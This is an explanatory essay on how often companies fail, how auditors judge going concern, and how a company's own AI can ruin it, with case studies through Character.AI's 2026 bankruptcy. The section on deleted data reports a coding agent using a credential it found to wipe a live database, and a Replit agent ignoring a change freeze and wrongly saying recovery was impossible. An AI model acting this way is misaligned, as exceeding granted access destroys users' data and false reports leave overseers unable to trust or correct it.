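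The hazard also hardly depended on age. A company that had been in the database for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for ten, and the pattern was similar across business sectors. However, fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant hazard implies, perhaps because they were still living on the money they had raised by listing. More companies may also last a very long time than a constant hazard implies, but sixty years of data is too short a record to tell. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a hazard of 0.1 a year, none of 100 million companies should reach the age of 200, yet some companies have. That calculation is very sensitive to the hazard, since at 0.058 about 900 would reach that age.

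### From disappearance to failure

At a hazard of 0.058 a year, the survival formula gives a listed company a 56% chance, exp(−0.58), of surviving ten years and a 44% chance of disappearing. The study also recorded why companies stopped reporting, and multiplying each cause's share by 44% gives the chance of disappearing for that reason within ten years.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Chance within ten years |
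|---|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% | 19.8% |
| Other | 28.0% | 12.3% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% | 6.7% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Privatisation | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout or new format | 1.2% | 0.5% |

About 44% of companies leave the record within ten years, but only about 3.5% leave it through bankruptcy or liquidation. The calculation assumes that the mix of causes stays the same as companies age. This is roughly true, since Daepp and colleagues found a near-constant hazard both for mergers and acquisitions and for the remaining deaths. Their other estimates of the hazard would change the 44% to between 40% and 48%, and would barely change the 3.5%.

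The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. "Other" and "unlisted" together account for 43% of the deaths, and some of those companies must have failed. An exchange may remove a company because its share price has collapsed, and the company may close a year later. If every death in those two categories were a failure, the ten-year chance of failing would be 22.5% instead of 3.5%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two. Mergers could push it higher still, because a company close to collapse may sell itself cheaply to avoid bankruptcy. The 3.5% is therefore best described as the rate of recorded bankruptcy and liquidation.

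The sample also includes only companies listed on a North American stock market, and it ends in 2009, so it provides no direct evidence about a private software vendor with 200 staff in 2026.

### Smaller companies and newer figures

Small businesses close much more often, especially when they are new. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of private-sector workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating ten years later. In the information industry, which includes software and publishing, the figure was 29.1%. The bureau counts workplaces, so a chain that shuts one shop adds a closure even though the company survives. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6% of businesses founded in March 2019 were still open in March 2024.

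The hazard for these businesses falls as they age. The 2013 group lost 20.4% of its members in the first year, a hazard of about 0.23, and the hazard averaged about 0.09 a year over the next nine. For an older group, which opened in March 1994, the Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin *Issues in Labor Statistics* (2010) found 26% still open after fifteen years. The bureau's *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives the figure after 23 years. The drop from 26% to 18% implies a hazard of about 0.046 a year, close to the rate for listed companies. Most listed companies have probably survived their most dangerous years before they appear in Compustat.

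There is little sign that new American businesses die faster than they used to. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a 2022 paper, compares businesses started from 1994 onwards with those from 1947 to 1954 and finds that survival fell more steeply in the earlier period.

Most closures aren't insolvencies, because many owners pay what they owe and close the company. British statistics count insolvencies separately, and *Company Insolvency Statistics December 2025* recorded 23,938 in England and Wales in 2025. Of these, 22,255 were liquidations, 1,495 were administrations (in which an outsider takes control and tries to rescue the company or sell its business) and 186 were voluntary arrangements with creditors. So about 93% of the companies that entered a formal insolvency procedure went straight into liquidation, which ends the legal entity. In the year to July 2026, one company in 199 entered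 insolvency (50.3 per 10,000), according to *Company Insolvency Statistics July 2026*.

The insolvency rate depends heavily on which companies are in the denominator. The register for England and Wales holds about 4.9 million companies, but many of them do no business. *Business insolvency demography 2015 to 2025* counts only about 2.1 million active businesses with the legal form of a company. In 2025, 22,455 businesses had at least one company enter insolvency. Dividing that number by 2.1 million gives about 1.1%, twice the official rate. Over ten years, the two rates imply a 5% or a 10% chance of insolvency.

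The base rate also changes with the economy. Forvis Mazars' *Monthly insolvency statistics* (2025) puts the peak in the 2008–09 recession at 113.1 insolvencies per 10,000 companies, more than double the present rate. Part of the fall since then is due to the register of companies more than doubling in size. Related companies can also fail together. About 60 connected property companies went into administration in June 2026, roughly a third of that month's administrations, so they shouldn't count as 60 independent failures.

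### What chief executives expect in ten years

The accounting and consulting firm PwC has asked chief executives how long their companies would stay economically viable on their current path. In PwC's *26th Annual Global CEO Survey*, published in January 2023, 39% answered ten years or less and 59% answered more than ten. The share answering ten years or less rose to 45% the following year. The latest published figure is 42%, from 4,701 chief executives who answered in the autumn of 2024 (PwC, 2025). PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026) gives no new figure, and the World Economic Forum's *Reinvention in a fragmenting world* (2026), an article about that survey, still cites the 2025 one.

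The 42% is close to the 44% of listed companies that disappear in ten years only by coincidence. The 42% is the share of executives who hold an opinion, while the 44% is the share of companies that stopped reporting sales, mostly for reasons other than failure. If the 42% were a forecast of bankruptcy, it would be twelve times the recorded rate of bankruptcy and liquidation in Daepp and colleagues' data, and nearly twice the figure that counts every "other" and "unlisted" death as a failure.

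The PwC result isn't a forecast of bankruptcy, mainly because the survey asked about the current path and few companies intend to stay on it. In the 2025 survey, 63% of the chief executives said they had already taken at least one significant step to change how their company makes money. An executive can consistently believe that the company would fail if it changed nothing, but that it will change and be fine. Nadella may well have this kind of fear about Microsoft.

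The answers also contain no probabilities. An executive who sees a 55% chance that the company will be finished by 2035 and one who is certain of it will probably both choose "10 years or less". A company can also stop being viable without going bankrupt, since its owners may sell or close it while it can still pay its debts.

The question doesn't isolate AI either. PwC published the first result within two months of ChatGPT's release and usually collects its answers the autumn before, so chatbots can't explain much of the original 39%. Workplace Insight's *Businesses are cautiously optimistic despite economic and technological uncertainty* reports that 42% of the doubters in the 2025 survey pointed to changes in regulation. AI may be a factor in particular industries. The share of pharmaceutical executives who doubted their company's viability rose from 28% in 2023 to 45% in 2025, and PwC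 thinks this probably reflects, among other things, a growing realisation of what AI could do to drug discovery. But PwC sells advice on reinventing companies and presents the results as a reason to reinvent them.

Doubt also seems to vary with company size. SME Futures' *CEOs' optimism surges as global economic growth outlook doubles* reports that in 2024, 56% of executives at companies with revenue below $100 million were doubters, against 45% overall. Small businesses do die more often, so the executives' doubts may be well founded. PwC could test this in 2033 by checking whether the companies whose leaders answered "ten years or less" in 2023 had disappeared more often than the others. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the worried executives might have saved their companies by acting on the worry.

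### What an auditor has to decide

Auditors consider a company's survival every year, over a much shorter period. Accountants normally prepare accounts on the assumption that the company is a going concern, meaning it will keep operating for the foreseeable future. They therefore treat a half-finished product as something the company will complete and sell. If the company is about to close, the same product may be worth only its value as scrap. Accountants make the going-concern assumption unless managers intend to liquidate the company or stop trading, or have no realistic alternative to doing so.

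The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the rules that auditors in many countries follow, issued a new standard on the subject in April 2025. The board presented it as a response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities (IAASB, 2025). The standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that use the calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts, which auditors will sign in 2028.

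The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) reproduces the full text of the standard, under which the auditor first looks for events or conditions that may cast significant doubt on the company's survival, before taking into account managers' plans to deal with them. Examples include loans that are about to fall due with no realistic prospect of renewal, the loss of a major customer, a substantial fall in the share price, the emergence of a highly successful competitor, and a long interruption caused by a cyber attack. AI could cause several of these, though the list doesn't mention it.

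Managers must assess whether the company can stay in business, and the auditor tests the method, assumptions and data behind that assessment, even if nothing seems wrong. If there are grounds for doubt, the auditor considers whether the managers' plans are feasible and sufficient, and whether the managers are willing and able to carry them out. A promise of money from a parent company isn't enough without evidence that the parent can and will pay.

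The auditor then reaches one of four conclusions:

- The assumption is appropriate and there is no "material uncertainty". The report says so under the heading "Going Concern" and adds that this is no guarantee.
- The assumption is appropriate, but there is a material uncertainty and the accounts disclose it properly. The auditor approves the accounts and adds a separate warning section.
- There is a material uncertainty that the accounts don't disclose properly. The auditor qualifies the opinion or declares the accounts misleading.
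- The assumption is inappropriate, because the company has no realistic way to continue. The auditor gives an adverse opinion, which means that the accounts as a whole can't be relied on.

The assessment must cover at least twelve months from the date the company approves its accounts. Suppose the contract-review company approves its 2027 accounts on 31 March 2028 and has a large loan due in January 2029. If customers are leaving and the bank won't commit to renewing the loan, the auditor will probably have to report a material uncertainty. If the bank has already extended the loan to 2032, there may be nothing to report, even if everyone involved expects general-purpose AI to have made the product worthless by 2031. The auditor must ask managers whether they know of threats beyond the twelve months, and ask them to evaluate any that come up. But a clean report in 2028 is only slight evidence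 against the claim about 2031.

### How often the warnings are right

A company can survive after a going-concern warning or fail without one. In older US studies, only about 10% of the companies that received a warning filed for bankruptcy within a year, and around half of the companies that went bankrupt had received no warning.

Newer figures for missed failures are no better. Ryu and Clifton, in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, studied 462 US companies that went bankrupt between 1990 and March 2020. Auditors had warned about 227 of them (49.1%) in audit opinions issued in roughly the fifteen months before bankruptcy. In the latest period, audits from 2017 to 2019, they had warned about 30 of 66. Within that group, the four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had warned about only 9 of their 34 bankrupt clients, while smaller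 firms had warned about 21 of 32. One possible reason is that the large firms have financially healthier clients, whose failures are harder to predict.

British auditors have a worse record of warning that a company may fail. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and Ji, 2024) examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022 and found that three out of four had no warning in the previous year's audit report. Among the big audit firms, the share of collapsed clients with a warning ranged from 20% at EY to 38% at KPMG. The share for smaller auditors was 17%, the reverse of the American pattern, so the size of the audit firm probably doesn't by itself explain how often auditors give a warning.

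The new international standard may improve on this, but the American precedent isn't encouraging. US rule-makers had also extended the responsibilities of managers and auditors shortly before Ryu and Clifton's last period, when the big firms' rate fell to its lowest point, 26.5%. That figure is based on only 34 companies, so it can't show that the new rules made things worse, but it suggests that they made no large improvement.

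Bankruptcy is too narrow a measure of what happens to companies after a going-concern warning. Audit Analytics (2020) traced the 1,873 US companies that received one in 2017. By the following year, 177 had ended or lost their registration with the securities regulator, and another 241 had gone private or out of business without filing the paperwork. Together that is 22%, although some were still operating as private companies. Many others continue in difficulty. In the 2025 financial year, more than 70% of US warnings went to companies that had also received one the year before, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*.

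In the older studies, the nine out of ten warnings that were not followed by bankruptcy were not necessarily errors. The auditor reports significant doubt, and neither the international nor the American rules attach a percentage to it. If every company that received a warning had a 10% chance of bankruptcy, every warning was reasonable. Missed failures are a little harder to excuse, but a company with a 2% chance of failing will occasionally fail, and if auditors warned about every such company, readers would soon ignore the warnings. Auditors may also hold back for worse reasons. Ryu and Clifton note that a client that survives after a warning may switch auditors.

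Likelihood ratios show roughly how informative a warning is to a lender. In Ryu and Clifton's sample, about 49% of bankrupt companies had a warning. Ideagen found warnings in 19.6% of US annual reports for 2025, which approximates the rate among companies that don't go bankrupt, because so few companies do. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by about 2.5 (49% divided by 19.6%). The absence of a warning multiplies them by about 0.6 (51% divided by 80%), which is modest reassurance. Neither ratio is exact, because the two rates come from different years.

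The average combines very different figures for small and large companies. Ideagen found warnings in 36% of reports from the smallest class of companies and in 0.3% of reports from the largest. If auditors warn about 66% of the small companies that go bankrupt, as the smaller audit firms did in Ryu and Clifton's last period, the ratio for a small company is only about 1.8. If they warn about 26.5% of the large ones, as the big firms did, the ratio for a large company is nearly 90. The ratio for large companies is based on nine warnings, and not every client of a big audit firm is large, so the true ratio could easily be half as big. Even then, a going-concern warning about a company like Salesforce would be far stronger evidence of danger than February's fall in share prices. A lender would learn little from the same warning about a small biotechnology company with no revenue, because many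 such companies receive one every year and carry on.

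## How AI that a company deploys could end it

The events that worry auditors, such as a loan falling due or a big customer leaving, usually build up over months. An AI system with access to a company's data or money, or to the public, can do as much damage in minutes. The company fails if its losses exceed the capital, credit and insurance that can absorb them, or if its cash runs out before it can repair the damage. The danger therefore depends on how large the loss is, how fast it grows and whether anyone can undo it, rather than on how alarming the error looks. A chatbot that swears at customers may make the news but cost the company almost nothing. An unremarkable error can use up the company's capital if the system repeats it a million times.

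### Capital and cash

A company's equity is what it owns minus what it owes. After an accident that costs L, of which insurers pay I, the company owes more than it owns if

L − I > E + N

where E is its equity before the accident and N is new money that investors put in. A loan doesn't help here, because it adds as much debt as cash. It does help the company to pay its bills in the meantime. If the company has cash C, can borrow a further B, spends s a month and takes in r, it can keep going for

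T = (C + B + N) / (s − r)

months, and it fails if the repair takes longer than that.

Suppose the contract-review company has $10 million in equity, $5 million in cash and a $3 million credit line, and spends $2 million a month. An AI agent then destroys its customer records, and every customer stops paying until the service is back. Without new investors, the company can last four months. A 30-hour outage would use up only about $83,000. But if rebuilding the records takes six months, the company runs out of cash and credit after four, even though it has lost $8 million of its equity and still owns more than it owes. An insurance payment in the ninth month would come too late.

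The amount a company can borrow is the least dependable number in the formula, because lenders may withdraw when they hear about the accident.

### Deleted data

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

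1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials.
2. It searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave the power to delete data.
3. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but the volume held the live database and its backups.

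Nobody had to confirm the deletion. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the agent had used an older route without that delay.

PocketOS's data loss was temporary, though accounts of the recovery conflict. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". That was true when Crane wrote the post, more than thirty hours after the deletion (the figure in the headlines). PocketOS was then running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it would recover anything newer. The next day, Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, and the company restored the complete records within thirty minutes. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Cooper confirmed this. Railway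 had kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

Even a temporary loss of data disrupted the car rental firms that used PocketOS. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS recovered because Railway had kept a separate backup that the agent's token couldn't delete. Without it, this work would have gone on for weeks, and customers might have left or sued faster than PocketOS could pay for the repair. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every route.

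An earlier accident ended in much the same way. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, Fortune reported. It told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to a post in the AI Incident Database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click way to restore a project, according to The Stack, and began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Since this was an experiment, Lemkin's business probably wasn't in much danger. But someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there, so after an accident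 like this a company should check for itself what it can recover.

Losing data can force a company to close, though. In June 2014 an intruder got into the cloud account of Code Spaces, which stored source code for programmers, and within about twelve hours had deleted most of the company's data and backups. Code Spaces closed because it couldn't afford both the repair and the refunds it owed. A person did this without AI, but an AI agent with the same access could do it too. We can't tell from the PocketOS and Replit cases how often such accidents close a company. Both became well known because somebody still in business posted about them, and a small firm that closed after a similar accident might never have made the news.

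### Losses faster than people can react

Restoring a backup doesn't reverse a payment or a trade. In the best-known case, automated trades nearly destroyed Knight Capital, an American broker, in 2012. Its software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but an AI agent with permission to trade could fail in the same way.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the causes, which went back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on eight servers, reusing a switch that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the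 installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

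Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees didn't act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. While looking for the fault, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Having people on hand to intervene helped little because they didn't know what was wrong and had no automatic way to stop the orders.

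Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). The SEC later put it at more than $460 million. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, stopping all orders after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

The accounts in Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) allow a comparison with the company's resources a month before the accident.

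| Knight Capital at 30 June 2012 | Amount | Loss of $460 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $365 million | 126% |
| Equity | $1,497 million | 31% |
| Equity without goodwill and other intangible assets | $1,064 million | 43% |

Knight still owned far more than it owed, but it risked running out of cash. It relied on funding that lenders renewed from day to day, and customers and trading partners were losing confidence in it. In a notice to shareholders, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a liquidity crisis that, unless resolved immediately, would have threatened its ability to stay in business.

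Investors did so within five days, by putting in $400 million for shares that could convert into about 73% of the company. The stock exchange normally required a shareholder vote on such a deal, but it had an exception for companies that couldn't survive the delay. Knight Capital Group (2012) named six of the investors, including GETCO, another trading firm. Knight combined with GETCO in July 2013, and the broker carried on as a subsidiary of the new group. Later that year, the SEC (2013) announced that the broker would pay a $12 million penalty.

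Whether Knight survived depends on how survival is defined, as it did for Digital Equipment. The business kept operating and its creditors did not lose money, but the earlier shareholders' stake shrank to about 27%, and within a year the parent company was no longer independent. Knight would probably have failed altogether if the loss had been several times larger, or if the investors had needed another week to agree.

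### Harm to others and lost permits

AI can also endanger a company by injuring people outside it. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

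Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The department judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about their safety. Cruise had told regulators about the collision without making the dragging clear. The company stopped running driverless cars throughout the United States, and by the end of the year its chief executive had resigned and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted to filing a false report with a federal agency.

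Cruise could easily have survived the accident if the direct costs had been the only problem. Fines from state and federal authorities came to about $2.1 million, and Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Together, the fines and settlement were less than 0.2% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016.

Losing the permits was far more serious. Cruise's fares had never come close to covering its costs, and it relied on GM to fund it until they did. Without permits, nobody could say when that would be. In the cash formula, its income fell to almost nothing, its spending stayed high, and the repair time depended on whether regulators trusted it again. GM put in another $850 million in June 2024, which gave it more time, and Cruise went back to testing with human drivers at the wheel. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business,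 and early in 2025 it absorbed what was left of Cruise and cut about half of the remaining jobs.

Cruise's business ended, but it is hard to say how much the accident contributed. GM's stated reasons were the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Both would have existed without the accident, though fourteen months without a driverless service must have made it harder to compete. The managers' conduct mattered as well as the software. Cruise might have kept its permits if its managers had given regulators a full account on the first day. A company that depends on a licence should judge the seriousness of an AI error partly by how the regulator will view both the error and the company's report of it.

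### An attacker and the company's own AI

An AI tool that can reach many of a company's systems is also useful to anyone who breaks in. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. According to Binance's account, published five days later and summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers spent months tricking employees into installing infected software. They then used one employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two engineers' machines. From there they reached the systems that approve withdrawals.

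People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quotes security specialists who saw no sign of it, but they spoke on 30 October, before Binance had published its account. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers Binance's own AI tool the new element. The fake recruiter, infected files, reused passwords and overly broad permissions did not require a language model. Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* reports an interview in which Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, said more generally that AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could.

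Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but that is little evidence about this theft, in which the attackers mostly exploited people and permissions. Segal's view fits Binance's account better. The AI tool was decisive only if the attackers had no other way to get from the first computer to the engineers' machines, and intruders were moving between computers on company networks long before language models existed. The tool probably made the theft quicker or easier, but nobody has shown that the attackers needed it.

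The size of the theft also depended on how much money the compromised systems could release. Binance said it had prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. A company that blocks 57 of 58 attacks can still fail if the remaining one takes more than the company's capital.

Binance has survived so far. It held about $171 billion, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist*, so the thieves took roughly 3.7% of the assets. That percentage understates how hard the loss was to absorb, because most of what an exchange holds belongs to its customers, and only its own money can cover a theft. Binance is a private company, so outsiders can't easily check how much of its own money it has.

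After the theft, a run by customers could have ended Binance. An exchange that is 3.7% short can repay the first customers to withdraw in full but may have nothing left for the last, so everyone has a reason to hurry. Binance suspended withdrawals, promised to cover the loss from company funds, and had replaced about 95% of the missing assets by the time it began to reopen on Sunday 1 November. Customers then withdrew $4.6 billion and deposited just over $1 billion. The Block reported that by 3 November Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets and frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, and that hourly deposits exceeded withdrawals. Zhao said withdrawals were working normally again and users had lost nothing.

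If Binance gets all the frozen money back, the theft will have cost it about $3.5 billion. A smaller exchange would not have survived that. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after losing bitcoins worth less than half a billion dollars at the time.

### What insurance covers in 2026

Insurance can protect a company's capital from a loss, but many business policies were written before companies used AI agents and don't mention them. Whether those policies pay depends on wording intended for other kinds of accidents. More familiar limits on coverage would also apply to each of the losses above.

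| Loss | Policy that might pay | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the company's data | Cyber insurance | Some policies cover only attacks, not the company's own mistakes |
| Automated trades lose money | Hardly any | Professional and cyber policies usually exclude trading losses |
| A driverless car injures someone | Motor liability insurance | Pays the injured person, but not for lost permits and rarely for fines |
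| Hackers steal digital assets | Crime or specialist digital-asset insurance | Limits are far below $6.3 billion |

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Verisk defines generative AI as systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Coding agents and chatbots clearly fit this definition, but software that only steers a car may not. Such a clause could leave a company uninsured against lawsuits over harm to chatbot users, such as those against Character.AI.

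The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, by anyone. For a company that sells AI contract review, a professional liability policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless, because almost any complaint about the product would involve AI.

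Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for mistakes it made while its accuracy stayed at 95%. A single disastrous error by an agent that normally works well might therefore need different cover.

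Suppose the contract-review company's AI misses the same dangerous clause in hundreds of contracts, and compensating its clients would cost $13 million. If its professional liability insurance pays $5 million, the company has to find the other $8 million, which its $10 million of equity can absorb if it can raise the cash in time. If the policy excludes AI, the company has to cover the whole $13 million and owes $3 million more than it owns. Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering AI, because a fault in one widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

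The company could also protect itself by raising more capital from its investors or by limiting its liability in its contracts, as many software vendors do. If each client had agreed to claim no more than a year's fees, and a court upheld the limit, the $13 million might shrink to an amount the company could pay without insurance.

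## How to show that AI caused a company's failure

People who say that AI caused a company to fail may mean that the company's own AI did more damage than the company could survive, that the company lost its customers to a competitor's AI, or that it sold an AI product for less than the product cost to run. These claims need different evidence because each compares the real company with a different hypothetical version of it.

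| Claim | Counterfactual to estimate |
|---|---|
| Its own AI ended it | The same company, with an AI system that did no harm |
| A competitor's AI ended it | The same company, in a market without that AI |
| It sold AI at a loss | The same company, with higher prices or cheaper computing |

If a company sold AI at a loss, imagining it without AI won't show what caused its failure, because it would have had nothing to sell. Remedies also differ by cause, since good backups protect a company like PocketOS from its own agent but won't bring back customers who have moved to ChatGPT.

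### Character.AI's losses

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters and companions. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and two years later investors valued it at $1 billion. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, and commentators soon offered all three explanations.

Those who blamed Character.AI's failure on its own AI pointed to the lawsuits. Mint reports that the company faced investigations by US states and foreign regulators, and private suits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. The company disputes the states' account of its safety. Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several suits by families, and Kentucky and Pennsylvania sued the company that year, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

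BetaKit placed more emphasis on competitors, arguing that most users could now create a similar character on a leading general-purpose model. It also quoted Jason Koebler, a reporter at 404 Media, who thought the company had used up its money running a product that brought in little revenue.

The court filings contain enough figures to test Koebler's explanation. Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026) reports that from January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits. Dividing both by eight gives monthly averages to compare with August's revenue.

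| Character.AI in 2026 | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue in August | 5.3 |
| Computing, average | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits, average | 2.5 |
| Loss | 8 to 9 |
| Other costs that the loss implies | about 4 to 5 |

Legal fees are in the last row, presumably along with marketing, moderation and app-store commissions. Even if legal fees were the whole row, which they surely weren't, Character.AI would still have lost about $4.2 million a month without them, because computing and staff cost $9.5 million and revenue was $5.3 million. Computing alone cost more than the company earned. The comparison isn't exact, since August's computing bill may have been below average, but it would have had to be far below average to change the result.

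The lawsuits could also have hurt revenue by driving users away. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop people under 18 from chatting with its characters, partly in response to regulators (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put monthly users at 20 million in February 2025. That number had fallen to about 12 million at the time of the bankruptcy.

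But more users might have made the losses worse. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* estimates that in August the company earned about 44 cents per active user and spent 58 cents on computing for each. At those averages, regaining the missing 8 million users would have added $1.1 million to the monthly loss. The teenagers who left may have cost less or brought in more revenue than the average user, but the published figures give no evidence of this.

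The computing was cheap. Users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, so if they did this all month, 58 cents paid for about 60 hours of conversation, or about a cent an hour. But the company earned even less than that from each hour.

### Whether the lawsuits mattered anyway

Many young companies lose money for years and survive because investors expect them to become profitable. Character.AI had reasons to hope it would survive too. It had cut its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026, partly by adapting models that other companies had released openly instead of developing its own. Its revenue had risen from $2.8 million in December 2025 to $5.3 million in August.

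Character.ai hadn't run out of cash either. *Les documents relatifs à la faillite de Character.ai* reports that the company held about $57 million in cash and investments when it filed. At a loss of $8.5 million a month, that would have lasted six to seven months.

A simple projection shows how much more it might have needed. Revenue had been growing by about $0.31 million a month. If that had continued while costs stayed the same, a monthly loss of g would have shrunk to zero after g/0.31 months, and the losses along the way would have added up to

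g² / (2 × 0.31)

For g = $8.5 million, that is 27 months and about $116 million in total. The company had $57 million, so it needed roughly another $60 million. That is much less than the few hundred million dollars its executives had discussed raising in the summer of 2025, at a valuation above $1 billion, according to *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau.

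By the same formula, $57 million could have covered a loss that started at about $6 million a month. If legal fees made up more than $2.5 million of the $8.5 million, then without them Character.AI could have reached profitability on its own money. The published accounts of the filings don't separate legal fees from other costs, so the fees may have been that high.

The projection may be too optimistic. The company had introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which it could do only once. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* (May 2026) described users in revolt over the advertisements, usage limits and other changes. If revenue had grown half as fast, total losses would have doubled to about $231 million.

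Still, the company needed outside money, and the lawsuits seem to have made that harder to get. The company contacted 28 possible partners, but only one made an offer, and it proved unworkable, Finance.ua reports. In its court papers, the company said litigation and regulatory risk had put off buyers and investors. Its lawyers also wrote that Disney, which wanted a licence to its technology, had insisted on completing the deal through Chapter 11, according to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). Under the draft court order, the old company would keep its liabilities and Disney wouldn't inherit the lawsuits. That probably explains why Character.AI filed in October, with half a year's cash left.

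Two of the three claims may both be true. If Character.AI had covered its costs, it wouldn't have needed a rescuer, and without the lawsuits it might have found one. When two causes are necessary, removing either would have saved the company, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the failure each one caused.

The company's account of the investors is self-interested, since managers would rather blame lawsuits than a poor business. But the auction is a partial check on that account, because bidders could buy the business without its past liabilities.

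### The sale

At the end of November, the opening bid for the app and the business was $10 million, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). That bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, won with an offer worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence with a $20 million offer. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* notes that neither sale is final until a judge approves it.

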